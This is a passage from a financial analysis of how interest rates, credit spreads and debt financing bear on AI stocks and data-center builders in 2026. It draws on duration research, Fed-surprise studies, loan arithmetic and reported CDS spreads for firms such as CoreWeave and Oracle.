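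Alaska Air in 1999 is a worked example of short duration. Its forecast payments over the first ten years made up 64% of the share price and arrived after 4.8 years on average. Later payments made up the remaining 36% and arrived after 19.3 years on average. The weighted average was 10.0 years, which implies that a one-percentage-point rise in the discount rate would lower the share price by about 9%.

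Their example of long duration was Amazon in the same year. It had just lost $720 million, and they forecast that it would consume cash for another seven years. To make up for these early losses, the later payments had to be worth about 121% of the company's market value. Their inputs give Amazon a duration of about 23 years, which means its value would fall by roughly 21% for each percentage-point rise in rates.

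The method is better for ranking companies by duration than for measuring their durations. It uses a 12% discount rate and no growth after year ten for every company, so the later payments always have a duration of 19.3 years. Only a company that burns cash can have a longer overall duration. The forecasts also make growth fade very quickly. A company whose sales doubled last year is forecast to grow by about 29% this year and 11% the next. If an AI company keeps growing much faster than that, the method understates how far away its profits are.

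In *Duration-Driven Returns*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) linked duration to more easily observed features of companies. Companies with high current profits tend to have short duration, since those profits are large compared with the ones still to come. Companies that invest little and pay out a lot also tend to have short duration. Companies with high valuations tend to have long duration, because investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

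They also used dividend futures, contracts on the dividends a single company will pay in a given year, to test whether investors treat near and distant payments differently. Between 2010 and 2019, contracts on the next year's dividends earned about 8% a year more than their market risk seemed to justify. For dividends four years away, the excess was about 4% and varied little by type of company. Investors therefore seem to accept lower risk-adjusted returns on more distant payments, so using one discount rate for all years is a simplification.

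Dechow and colleagues also found that long-duration shares earned lower average returns. Another explanation they offered was that investors are too optimistic about fast-growing companies and end up disappointed. If AI stocks were expensive because investors hoped for too much, a fall in their prices could look like the effect of a higher discount rate even if the discount rate hadn't changed.

### Which AI stocks have long duration

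AI companies earn their money at very different times, so not all AI stocks are bets on the distant future. A successful chip maker sells its products today and collects the cash within months. A hyperscaler also has large profits, but it spends much of the money on data centers, so shareholders have to wait for the return. An AI lab that runs at a loss needs new funding for years before it can pay shareholders anything.

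Three hypothetical companies illustrate these differences in numbers. Each has a 9% discount rate and grows 3% a year in the long run.

| Company | When shareholders get cash | Loss if the discount rate rises to 9.5% for good |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | From next year, growing 13% a year until year ten | 8.8% |
| Hyperscaler | Nothing for five years, then steady payments | 9.8% |
| AI lab | Burns cash for five years, pays nothing until year eleven | 13.9% |

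The lab in this example has early losses with a present value equal to a fifth of the company's value, much like Amazon in 1999. These losses make its shares more sensitive to higher rates than the wait for profits alone would. Without them, higher rates would lower its value by 11.8% if profits were ten years away.

If rates were the main cause, shares in labs should fall most, and hyperscalers should fall at least as much as chip makers. The gap between the first two rows of the table is small and depends on the assumptions. A hyperscaler that kept paying out half its profits would have a shorter duration. Hyperscalers also combine high profits, which Gormsen and Lazarus link to shorter duration, with high investment, which they link to longer duration. A chip maker's duration would also be shorter than in the table if investors expected its current sales boom to end within a few years.

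A temporary increase would affect the three companies almost equally. A quarter-point increase lasting two years would lower each company's value by about 0.5%.

This reasoning leaves out uncertainty about the profits themselves. A chip maker's profits may be expected soon, but they depend on how much its customers spend, and those customers may cut back when borrowing becomes expensive. Its shares can therefore fall sharply when rates rise, even if they have short duration.

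### When rates rise because growth improves

So far only the discount rate has changed, which rarely happens in practice. Whatever raises interest rates often affects profits too.

Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, separate three reasons for a change in the long-run real interest rate. Their equation is

real rate = pure discounting + γ × expected growth − uncertainty

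Expected growth raises real rates because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. γ (gamma) measures the strength of this effect. Uncertainty lowers real rates because worried people save more and want safe assets. "Pure discounting" is the part of real rates that growth and uncertainty don't explain. It could reflect impatience, but the paper describes flows of foreign money into a country's assets as a more likely cause of most changes.

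Only pure discounting has the full effect on share prices that duration implies. When expected growth improves, r and g both rise, and the price depends on the difference between them. The authors estimated γ at about 2, so if investors expect the economy to grow a quarter of a point faster, the real rate should rise by about half a point. Go back to the company that grows at 3% and is worth 16.7 times next year's profit, and let r rise from 9% to 9.5%:

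- If its own growth stays at 3%, it loses 7.7%.
- If its growth rises to 3.5%, its value doesn't change.
- If its growth rises to 4%, it gains about 9%.

An electric utility might be in the first position and a company that sells AI in the last. The same rise in interest rates can therefore hurt the average company and help the companies whose growth caused it.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected powerful AI soon, real interest rates should already be high. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher return. Rising real rates could therefore be a sign of either growing confidence in AI or fear of it. The difference matters for share prices because only growing confidence comes with higher expected profits.

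When uncertainty drives investors into Treasuries, the safe rate falls but the risk premium on shares rises. The discount rate for shares may therefore stay the same or even rise while Treasury yields fall, so lower yields don't necessarily make shares worth more.

Gormsen and Lazarus measured these effects using professional forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates for 12 rich countries between 1990 and 2023, and option prices as a gauge of uncertainty. In the US, the long-run real rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points over that period. Lower expected growth accounted for most of the decline, and pure discounting for about 35%. The common claim that falling interest rates drove up US share prices for three decades therefore holds for only about a third of the fall in rates.

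They also found practically no relationship in the US between three-year stock returns and changes in the ordinary 10-year yield. For pure discounting, however, a one-point rise went with a 19% fall in the market, which makes the market's duration about 19, more than twice that of a 10-year bond. A common shortcut, dividing the share price by the dividend, gives a duration of around 40.

The estimate of 19 is rough because the period contains only eleven separate three-year stretches, and the reported margin of error ranges from about 4 to 34. The authors regard it as a lower bound because errors in measuring pure discounting would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Their estimate for all 12 countries was only about 10, which they attribute partly to poorer data outside the US.

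### What stocks did when rates rose in the past

The Fed's effect on shares is easiest to isolate on days when it surprised investors. In *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, Bernanke and Kuttner (2004) examined 131 days between June 1989 and December 2002 on which the Fed met or changed its target. They used fed funds futures to split each decision into the part investors had expected and the part they hadn't. Ben Bernanke was then a Fed governor and later became its chairman.

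On average, a surprise rate increase of a quarter of a percentage point coincided with a fall of about 1.2% in US stocks that day. The expected part of a rate decision had little effect on prices. If that pattern holds, an increase that investors already consider nearly 95% likely should barely move shares when it is announced, because investors adjusted prices as the odds rose.

A few unusual days strongly influenced the result. Without six of them, including two in 2001 when emergency rate cuts sent shares soaring, the reaction to a quarter-point surprise shrinks to about 0.6%. Surprises that only moved a decision forward or back, without changing the expected level of rates three months later, had no clear effect, as one would expect from the present-value argument.

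Their explanation for the reaction fits that argument much less well. They used a statistical model to divide the fall in share prices into the parts due to lower expected dividends, higher expected real rates and higher expected returns on shares above the safe rate, which can be read as a higher risk premium. In their main results, real rates explained less than one percentage point of a fall of about 11.6%, while the risk premium explained just over half of the fall and dividends most of the rest. These figures come from monthly data, where the measured reactions are about twice as large. In the model, the effect of a surprise on real rates almost disappeared within four months, so it had little influence on the value of distant profits.

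Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) looked directly at bond yields and reached a somewhat different conclusion. After 1994, a Fed surprise that raised expected short-term rates by one percentage point raised the 10-year yield by 45 basis points. They attributed 29 of those basis points to pure discounting. Bond investors apparently expected the effects to last much longer than four months. If those investors were right, discounting explains more of the reaction than Bernanke and Kuttner thought. Gormsen and Lazarus also found a small, weakly significant rise in growth expectations after surprise increases, which may mean investors took the increases as a sign that the economy was stronger than they had believed.

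In Bernanke and Kuttner's monthly figures, technology stocks reacted to the Fed about 1.3 times as much as the market, and telecommunications stocks 1.4 times as much. Energy and utility stocks reacted about half as much as the market or less. But technology stocks typically moved 1.6 times as much as the market in that period, for all kinds of reasons, so their reaction to the Fed was, if anything, smaller than usual. The data were also too noisy to rule out that every industry reacted equally.

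If distant profits make shares sensitive to rates, growth stocks, which are expensive relative to their companies' assets, should do worse than cheap "value" stocks when rates rise. Maloney and Moskowitz, of the investment firm AQR, tested this with monthly US data from 1954 to 2019 and shorter series for Britain, Germany and Japan. They compared several measures of the difference in returns between value and growth stocks with the level of interest rates and with changes in them.

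The level of rates made no clear difference. Value stocks tended to beat growth stocks when long-term rates rose, but the result was statistically significant only in comparisons of companies within the same industry. Growth stocks did better when short-term rates rose, contrary to the duration argument. The clearest pattern was that growth stocks did worse when long-term rates rose relative to short-term ones. This explained only a small part of the large swings in relative performance between the two groups. The relationship was weaker in Britain and Japan and absent in Germany.

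The link wasn't stable over time either. It was strong in the 2010s and in the 1970s, when rates were high, but it reversed for part of the 1990s. Alpha Architect's *The Relationship Between the Value Premium and Interest Rates*, which summarizes the version of the study published in 2021, adds a counterexample. In the year after August 2019, long-term rates rose by about a percentage point relative to short-term rates, yet value stocks fell further behind growth stocks.

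These results show that the usual rule of thumb is unreliable, but they don't refute the arithmetic behind it. Maloney and Moskowitz looked at rates without separating out what had moved them, and Gormsen and Lazarus also found no pattern when they did the same. They sorted US companies into five groups by duration, and raw changes in the 10-year yield affected all five about equally. When they isolated pure discounting, a one-point rise went with a fall of about 10% for the group with the shortest duration and about 30% for the group with the longest.

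Value stocks crashed and then recovered strongly between 2020 and 2023, as interest rates fell and then rose steeply. They outperformed growth stocks by about 30% over those years, and Gormsen and Lazarus attributed about 10 percentage points of that to pure discounting. The timing fitted the duration argument well, but about two thirds of the gain had some other cause.

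## How borrowing costs reach the companies that build data centers

Higher interest rates add little to the annual payments on a data center, because most of each payment repays principal. But a heavily indebted project may have so little money left after those payments that even a small increase takes a large share of it. In autumn 2026, borrowing became much more expensive for some AI companies, with most of the increase coming from lenders' fear of default and far less from higher safe interest rates.

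### Who pays for AI data centers

Hyperscalers pay for data centers partly with profits from older businesses such as advertising, online retail and software. They cover the rest by selling bonds, usually at a fixed interest rate.

Neoclouds don't have those profits, so they borrow against what they own. The collateral may be their AI chips or a contract in which a customer such as Microsoft promises to rent them. Lenders often value the contract more than the chips because it specifies who will pay and for how long. Some loans come from banks and others from private credit funds, which lend money raised from insurers, pension funds and other investors.

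Many projects also have their own company, which owns a single site and borrows in its own name. If the project fails, its lenders can take the site and its rental income, but they usually have no claim on the firm that set up the company. Lenders therefore care a great deal about the tenant and any guarantee from a larger company.

The best recent totals come from the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November. Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Technology companies with investment-grade credit ratings, which rating agencies give to fairly safe borrowers, issued most of it. This kind of borrowing grew from less than 6% of all investment-grade bonds sold by companies outside finance in 2023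 to about 31% in 2026.

Debt is only part of what these companies have promised to pay. A hyperscaler that agrees to a long data center lease has committed to years of payments, but if the building isn't finished, the lease may not yet appear on its balance sheet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that such commitments at seven companies had grown faster than their debt. The table also uses figures from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

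| Fed estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $680 billion | New debt for advanced computing, 2026 up to October |
| More than $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding in October |
| More than $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies in mid-2026 |
| About $3 trillion | Future leases, guarantees and similar commitments that don't appear as debt |
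| Nearly $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in this financing |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some of the money several times. They are also incomplete. Private credit deals are hard to track, and the Fed warned that they make the true total harder to measure.

By late July, borrowers worldwide had raised $334.5 billion in bonds and loans for AI infrastructure projects alone in 2026, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to 中财网's *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026). Three more months of borrowing probably can't explain the whole gap between this figure and the Fed's $680 billion. The Fed also seems to count general bonds sold by technology companies, which can spend the money on things other than AI infrastructure.

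Chip makers take part in the financing too. They often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips used as collateral, and some own shares in the companies that buy the chips. The Fed called this "circular financing". If a neocloud fails, its supplier can lose a customer and an investment and have to pay out on the guarantee at the same time.

### From the policy rate to a loan payment

The interest rate on any of these debts is a safe rate plus a credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays because it might default. How quickly a Fed rate increase reaches the borrower depends on whether the debt's rate is floating or fixed.

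Most bank loans and private credit loans have floating rates. In the US, the lender typically starts from SOFR, an overnight rate that stays close to the federal funds rate, and adds a margin written into the contract. If SOFR is 3.9% and the margin is 4.1 percentage points, the borrower pays 8%. If the Fed then raises rates by a quarter point, the borrower pays 8.25% from the contract's next reset date, which is usually within three months.

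A company that sells a fixed-rate bond pays interest based on the Treasury yield and credit spread on the day of the sale, and later Fed decisions don't change that interest. But the rate on a new five-year bond already includes the increases investors expect. In November 2026 the 2-year Treasury yield reflected several increases beyond December, so a new bond cost more even though the Fed hadn't yet made them. Borrowers with floating rates can exchange them for fixed ones through an interest-rate swap, but the swap's fixed rate reflects the same expectations.

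The debts most exposed to the Fed are therefore floating-rate loans without a swap and debt that must soon be refinanced. Data-center loans can be short. AirTrunk, an Australian data-center operator, sought a three-year, $2 billion loan for its growth in Malaysia, according to The Star's *AirTrunk seeks US$2bil loan for Malaysia growth* (2026). A company with a loan like that will need to refinance long before its buildings wear out.

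CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion in October, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). Even if all of that debt had a floating rate, a quarter-point increase would add only about $125 million a year to its interest bill. The actual increase would be smaller because CoreWeave's debt includes fixed-rate bonds.

### A $10 billion data center

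Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which the owners put in $3 billion and borrow $7 billion. They repay the loan over five years in equal annual payments that cover both interest and principal. For a loan L at interest rate i over n years, the annual payment is

L × i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

At 8% this comes to $1.753 billion a year, and at 9% to $1.800 billion. The extra percentage point, equivalent to four quarter-point increases by the Fed, adds $46 million, or 2.6%. The increase is small because the owners have to repay the $7 billion at any interest rate. At 8%, interest makes up about a fifth of what they pay over the five years.

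Suppose the site earns $1.9 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. At 8%, the owners have $147 million left after paying the lenders, and at 9% they have $100 million. A 2.6% rise in payments therefore cuts their remaining cash by almost a third. The December increase alone, from 8% to 8.25%, would cut it by about 8%.

The size of this effect depends on how far the site's earnings exceed its payments.

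| Annual earnings | Left for owners at 8% | Left for owners at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | $47 million | less than $1 million | −99% |
| $1.9 billion | $147 million | $100 million | −32% |
| $2.5 billion | $747 million | $700 million | −6% |
| $3.5 billion | $1,747 million | $1,700 million | −3% |

The extra cost is $46 million in every row. It nearly wipes out the owners' cash in the first case and barely reduces it in the last. Higher rates therefore hurt weak projects much more than strong ones. If a neocloud has a large debt and little cash left for shareholders after paying its lenders, its shares can fall much further than the change in its interest bill would suggest.

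The same thin layer makes the owners just as vulnerable to other bad news. If the site earned 2.4% less than expected, the owners would lose as much as they would if the loan's interest rate rose by one percentage point. A six-month delay in opening would cost them $950 million in earnings, about twenty years of that extra interest. The example therefore gives some reason to worry about rates at heavily indebted companies, but more reason to worry about late construction, low rental prices and customers who don't pay.

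The calculation also assumes that the entire loan moves to 9%. With a fixed rate or a swap, existing payments wouldn't change, and higher rates would affect only the next project. Some projects that were worth building at 8% won't be at 9%, so higher rates may reduce the number of new data centers before they cause defaults.

### Why short chip lives matter more than the interest rate

A data center's building and power connections can last for decades. Its chips may keep working for years, but newer chips do more computing for the same electricity, so customers will pay less to rent the old ones. Lenders want their money back before the chips lose most of their value, so they tend to insist on repayment within a few years.

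The length of the loan has a far greater effect on payments than the interest rate. For the same $7 billion, the payments are:

| Repayment period | Annual payment at 8% | Annual payment at 9% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.72 billion | $2.77 billion | 1.8% |
| 4 years | $2.11 billion | $2.16 billion | 2.2% |
| 5 years | $1.75 billion | $1.80 billion | 2.6% |
| 10 years | $1.04 billion | $1.09 billion | 4.6% |
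| 20 years | $0.71 billion | $0.77 billion | 7.6% |

If lenders decided that the chips would stay useful for four years instead of five, annual payments at 8% would rise by $360 million, almost eight times the increase from an extra percentage point of interest. The site that earns $1.9 billion a year could no longer cover its payments.

Long loans are more sensitive to interest rates, because interest makes up more of each payment. A higher rate therefore raises the cost of financing a building with a twenty-year lease by a larger percentage than the cost of financing the chips inside it. Developers who own only the building and the power supply, while the tenant provides the chips, are closer to ordinary landlords in their exposure to rates.

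The five-year example also shows how much the owners depend on the site's value after the loan is repaid. At 8% they collect $147 million a year, or about $730 million in total, on an investment of $3 billion. To get their money back, they need the site to be worth roughly another $2.3 billion when the loan ends. The chips will be five years old by then, and if they are worth little, the building, the power connection and the remaining customer contracts will have to make up the difference.

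Many borrowers avoid large annual payments by repaying most of the loan at the end. Suppose the owners of the same site take a three-year loan and pay only interest until it comes due. At 8% they pay $560 million a year, which leaves them $1.34 billion. At 9% they pay $630 million. The increase reduces their remaining cash by only 5%, so the loan looks far safer than the one with equal payments.

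The danger comes in year three, when the whole $7 billion falls due. The owners must replace the loan, and new lenders will consider the three-year-old chips and the remaining customer contracts. If the lenders offer only $5 billion, the owners must find $2 billion at once, whereas the higher rate added just $70 million a year. The owners might have saved enough from earlier years to cover the gap. If they paid that cash out to shareholders or spent it on another data center, they may have to sell the site or default, even though it is still making money.

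Refinancing is also when a wider credit spread raises a company's borrowing costs. A borrower with a fixed margin pays the same margin until the loan expires, however worried investors become, and then faces the full increase at once. For a company with short loans, the interest rate it pays now is a poor guide to how safe the company is.

### Default insurance prices in October and November

A credit default swap, or CDS, pays out if a borrower defaults. Traders quote its price, called the spread, in basis points a year. On 14 October Oracle's five-year spread rose 26 basis points to 288, so insuring $100 of its debt for a year cost $2.88. Oracle is somewhere between the hyperscalers and the neoclouds. It is an old, profitable software company, but it has borrowed heavily to build data centers for AI customers.

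CoreWeave's spread passed 1,000 basis points at about the same time. Its bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, and its shares lost 15% in one session and another 6% after the market closed. The spread for SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, reached 424 basis points. Spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records, though Reuters noted they were much lower than Oracle's.

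| Date | CoreWeave | Oracle | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 Oct | above 1,000 | 288 | record, level not given |
| 5 Nov | record, level not given | — | — |
| 20 Nov | — | — | 145 |
| 24 Nov | above 1,200 | 356 | 143 in the morning |
| 25 Nov | up to 1,534 | above 356 | above 145 |

The figures come from several data companies whose prices don't always match, so small differences between dates aren't meaningful, but the overall rise is too large to be explained by differences between sources. On 25 November CoreWeave's spread rose by as much as 209 basis points, its largest increase on record, according to 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026). Alphabet and SpaceX also set records that day.

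A spread of 1,534 basis points implies about a 72% chance of default within five years. Sellers of insurance need to collect enough to cover their expected losses, so the spread is roughly the annual chance of default multiplied by the share of the money that lenders would lose. Traders usually assume a loss of 60%, and dividing 15.34% by 0.6 gives a default risk of about 25.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving five years is e^(−0.256 × 5), or about 28%.

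That isn't a forecast, because the spread covers both expected losses and the profit that sellers of insurance demand for taking a risk that would hurt them most in a crisis. The same calculation gives Nvidia about an 11% chance of default within five years, while companies with its AA credit rating have historically defaulted well under 1% of the time over that period. Some buyers also have no special view on default. A bank that has lent a lot to data centers may buy protection just to reduce its exposure. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying up these contracts in October.

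Nvidia's spread is also hard to use as a measure of AI risk because it may also reflect concerns about how the company is governed. On 23 November the board reinstated co-founder Jensen Huang as chief executive after he had left amid a scandal. The shares rose more than 30% that day, but the CDS spread stayed near its record and then passed it. On 25 November the rating agency S&P said it might lower Nvidia's rating by one notch within 90 days, citing weaknesses in the board's independence and succession planning. Creditors could reasonably welcome Huang's return less than shareholders, since lenders don't share in the extra profits if Nvidia does well.

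### Safe rates and default risk

CDS spreads are useful here because they largely leave out the safe interest rate, which a bond's yield includes along with compensation for risk. On 24 November, CoreWeave's 9.75% bond due in 2031 yielded more than 17%, according to 金融界's *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (2026), a machine-written brief based on data from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. Treasuries of similar length yielded roughly 5% at the time, which leaves about 12 percentage points for the risk of default and the difficulty of selling the bond. That is close to the CDS spread of more than 1,200 basis points on the same day, and the agreement between two separate markets makes the figure more believable despite the weak source.

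Roughly 70% of the yield therefore came from CoreWeave's own risk. A company usually sets a bond's interest rate close to the yield investors demand when it sells the bond, so the yield had probably risen by more than 7 percentage points since the sale. Even if safe yields had risen by one point over the same period, they would account for less than a seventh of the increase.

A 9.75% bond with five years to run that yields 17% is worth about 77 cents on the dollar. If safe rates were one percentage point lower and the spread stayed the same, the bond would yield 16% and be worth just under 80 cents. Holders would recover about 3 of the 23 cents they had lost.

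The two parts also moved in different directions during the autumn. CoreWeave's spread rose by about half between mid-October and its high on 25 November, while the 10-year Treasury yield on 20 November was more than a third of a percentage point below its early-October peak. Reuters reported that CoreWeave's spread reached a record on 5 November, when the 2-year Treasury yield seems to have fallen 12 basis points.

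Oracle's spread rose by 68 basis points in the six weeks to 24 November, about twice the rise of about 35 basis points in Treasury yields between the Fed's July and September meetings. A company like Oracle faced both increases if it needed to borrow.

This division is only arithmetic, and it may understate the Fed's influence. In the $10 billion example, moving from 8% to 9% reduces the cushion between earnings and payments by a third. Lenders will then worry more about default and ask for a wider spread, so a higher safe rate can cause part of the widening. On 5 November Reuters linked the neoclouds' financing problems to the rise in US rates in late summer and said that higher rates had already limited smaller firms' ability to raise money. The timing in mid-October also fits, since CoreWeave's shares and bonds came under pressure just as higher-than-expected inflation data increased fears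 of another Fed rate increase.

However, higher safe rates affect indebted companies in every industry, so if they were the main reason for the wider spreads, spreads should also have widened for borrowers such as retailers and airlines. The Fed reported in November that Treasury yields had risen markedly since its previous report, yet spreads on investment-grade bonds had hardly changed. Spreads on high-yield or "junk" bonds, issued by companies with weaker credit ratings, had widened only slightly. Overall, corporate spreads were still below their long-run medians. The pressure was therefore concentrated in AI companies.

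The Fed prepared most of that report before the November falls, and the calm only partly lasted. On 25 November the spread on the CDX investment-grade index, which tracks the cost of default insurance on a range of US companies, rose to its highest since 31 March. This was a mild reaction compared with the records at CoreWeave and Oracle. In the junk-bond market, debt tied to data-center developers such as CoreWeave and Galaxy Digital led the losses on 5 November, according to Cailian Press's *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026).

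A high yield on an old bond raises CoreWeave's interest bill only when the company borrows again. It still pays 9.75% on the bond due in 2031, whatever the bond trades for. Replacing $5 billion of debt at 17% instead of 9.75% would add about $360 million a year to its interest bill, nearly three times the most a quarter-point Fed increase could add on all of its debt. CoreWeave could probably borrow more cheaply against chips and good customer contracts, since those lenders would be paid first, but each such loan leaves less for the holders of its ordinary bonds.

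Investors disagreed about whether the fall in AI debt prices had gone too far. Robert Cohen of the bond manager DoubleLine, which had previously warned of an AI bubble, thought prices now reflected the risks and the debt was worth buying. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, agreed that the debt was better value than before but thought prices had not yet settled at a reasonable level.

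### Banks that sold or limited data-center loans

In early November the Dutch bank ING was trying to sell about $500 million of data-center loans, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) repeated the details. ING offered 12 loans in an auction, with bids of at least $10 million due by 19 November. The loans included debt of the data-center operators Vantage and CyrusOne.

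The package also included a $25 million share of the debt on a huge site in New Mexico that is part of Stargate, a building program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Oracle had already sent the site's developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that can excuse a company from its obligations after events beyond its control. A buyer therefore had a reason to ask for a discount on this loan regardless of interest rates.

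By 18 November ING and Société Générale were together trying to sell up to $800 million of data-center debt, some of it tied to Oracle projects, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). The newspaper linked the sales to banks' growing caution about AI and to fears of tighter regulation after the midterm elections.

These sales are weak evidence of a credit crisis. Banks routinely sell loans to free up capital or reduce their exposure to one industry, as International Business Times pointed out. The $800 million is also less than 0.1% of the exposure the Fed found at the largest US banks, though ING and Société Générale aren't among them. The prices buyers offered would be the most useful information. A price of 99 cents on the dollar would suggest a routine sale, while 80 cents would mean that buyers expected serious losses.

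Banks had also started to hold back before the Fed's September increase. In July Crédit Agricole tried to sell about $19 million of a Hong Kong data-center loan because it had reached its limit on lending to the industry. Morgan Stanley was considering a deal to transfer some of the risk of its data-center loans to outside investors, and the asset manager Voya had begun to restrict investments that depended on long AI contracts with large technology companies, according to 中财网. A bank at its limit may refuse a good loan at any interest rate. The borrower then has to go to private credit funds or bond investors, who may charge more.

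By late October, lenders in general had become more selective. Coen (2026), in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective*, attributed this to doubts about data centers as a type of property and to local opposition to building them, neither of which has much to do with the Fed.

Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-center projects run by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale, according to a Bloomberg News report cited by Reuters. This could affect these companies as much as a lender's decision, because a loan secured mainly by a Microsoft contract becomes riskier with any sign that Microsoft might delay or dispute its payments.

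### Why hyperscalers can keep building

The largest technology companies can still build at November's interest rates. Suppose a hyperscaler earns $100 billion a year and borrows the entire $10 billion for a data center. An extra percentage point of interest would cost it $100 million a year before tax, or 0.1% of its profit. It could also pay in cash, but it would then give up the roughly 4% to 5% that the cash could earn in Treasuries.

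A hyperscaler also doesn't need to match the length of its loans to the life of its chips. A neocloud's lenders rely on particular chips and contracts for repayment, while a hyperscaler's bondholders have a claim on the whole company. If one data center earns less than expected, the hyperscaler can still pay the interest from its advertising or software profits. It can therefore sell bonds that last far longer than the chips and spread the repayments over many years.

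CDS spreads seemed to reflect this distinction. On 24 November, Oracle's spread rose 7% and CoreWeave's 8.5%, while Amazon's and Meta's rose just over 2%, from much lower levels, according to 金融界. Amazon's and Meta's spreads were high by their own past standards, which shows that investors saw some added risk, but even a record spread can be too small to change a company's plans.

Smaller companies can use a hyperscaler's financial strength to help them borrow if it agrees to be their tenant. On 19 November, in the middle of the S&P 500's seven-day losing streak, the investment firm Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million bond deal to buy a newly built data center in northern Virginia that Amazon leases (Coen, 2026, *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*). The deal uses commercial mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of the mortgage payments on commercial property, so investors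 would depend mainly on Amazon's rent. The plan doesn't prove that investors would accept the price, but Blue Owl evidently thought it could sell bonds backed by a data center with the right tenant.

Hyperscalers are not completely insulated from borrowing costs, and their exposure has been growing. According to 樊, the Fed found that strong cash flow had reduced their need for debt compared with the telecommunications companies of the 1990s, at least until 2026. The growth in their bond sales suggests that profits no longer cover everything they want to build. The more they borrow, the more their costs depend on Treasury yields and credit spreads, as other borrowers' costs do.

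Hyperscalers have also taken on some of the risk of weaker companies. If a hyperscaler guarantees a neocloud's lease and the neocloud fails, the hyperscaler may have to pay the rent. Cailian Press's *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026) reported the Fed's warning that in a downturn hyperscalers would be exposed to larger losses than their balance sheets showed. Such guarantees cost nothing while the neocloud keeps paying, so the expense appears only when credit is already hard to get.

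Higher borrowing costs will probably change which companies build data centers. Hyperscalers can finish their own sites and may be able to buy unfinished ones cheaply from developers that have run out of money. Neoclouds have fewer choices if they must refinance soon. Chip makers' sales depend more on how much is built than on who owns it, so Nvidia loses sales only if the hyperscalers don't make up for the orders that smaller companies can no longer afford.

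## What investors doubted about AI spending, and how higher rates added to it

In autumn 2026, investors worried mainly that AI might never earn enough to repay what companies were spending on it. In November, the US midterm elections, equipment shortages and a leadership crisis at Nvidia gave them more reasons to sell. Higher interest rates added to these doubts mostly by raising the amount a data center has to earn to be worth building. Some projects would still be worth building with higher rates or lower earnings alone, but not with both, and every cancelled project reduces revenue for chip makers and other suppliers.

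### Late-October results and spending plans

Alphabet, Google's parent company, surprised investors on 28 October with lower revenue and profit than analysts had forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). Microsoft and Amazon published results the same week, and all three companies planned to keep spending heavily on data centers and chips. Big technology shares fell sharply on Friday 30 October. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) linked the fall to doubts about whether such spending could last.

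Five technology companies were on course to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which was reducing their cash flow. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that fears about this spending helped erase $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies. Other news probably contributed to the fall. Intel was down more than 25% soon after the market opened on 30 October, according to a photo caption in a later Reuters report.

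The spending plans themselves had hardly changed since the summer. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected four companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital expenditure, shown here in billions of dollars:

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
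| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Between July and September the four spent more than $210 billion, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total for the year to more than $515 billion. To finish the year at $720 billion to $740 billion, they would need to spend roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third. That lack of growth is a problem for suppliers whose share prices reflect expectations of rapid growth.

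Hyperscalers' shareholders feared that the companies were spending too much on AI, while chip makers' shareholders had reason to worry that the hyperscalers would soon spend less.

Microsoft's $5 billion cut is weak evidence of second thoughts about AI. The company blamed late deliveries of data-center capacity by other firms.

### Whether revenue can repay the spending

A rough estimate of the revenue AI needs starts with $730 billion, the middle of the October range. If everything the four companies buy wears out in five years, and they want to earn 9% a year on their money, they need about $188 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. At 10% they need $193 billion. The extra percentage point adds about $5 billion a year, which is small compared with the cost of the equipment itself.

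This estimate is too high, because buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and some of the money, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. If half of the money bought things that last twenty years, the companies would need about $134 billion a year at 9%. But that would repay only the 2026 spending, and if they spend as much again in 2027, they will need another $134 billion a year.

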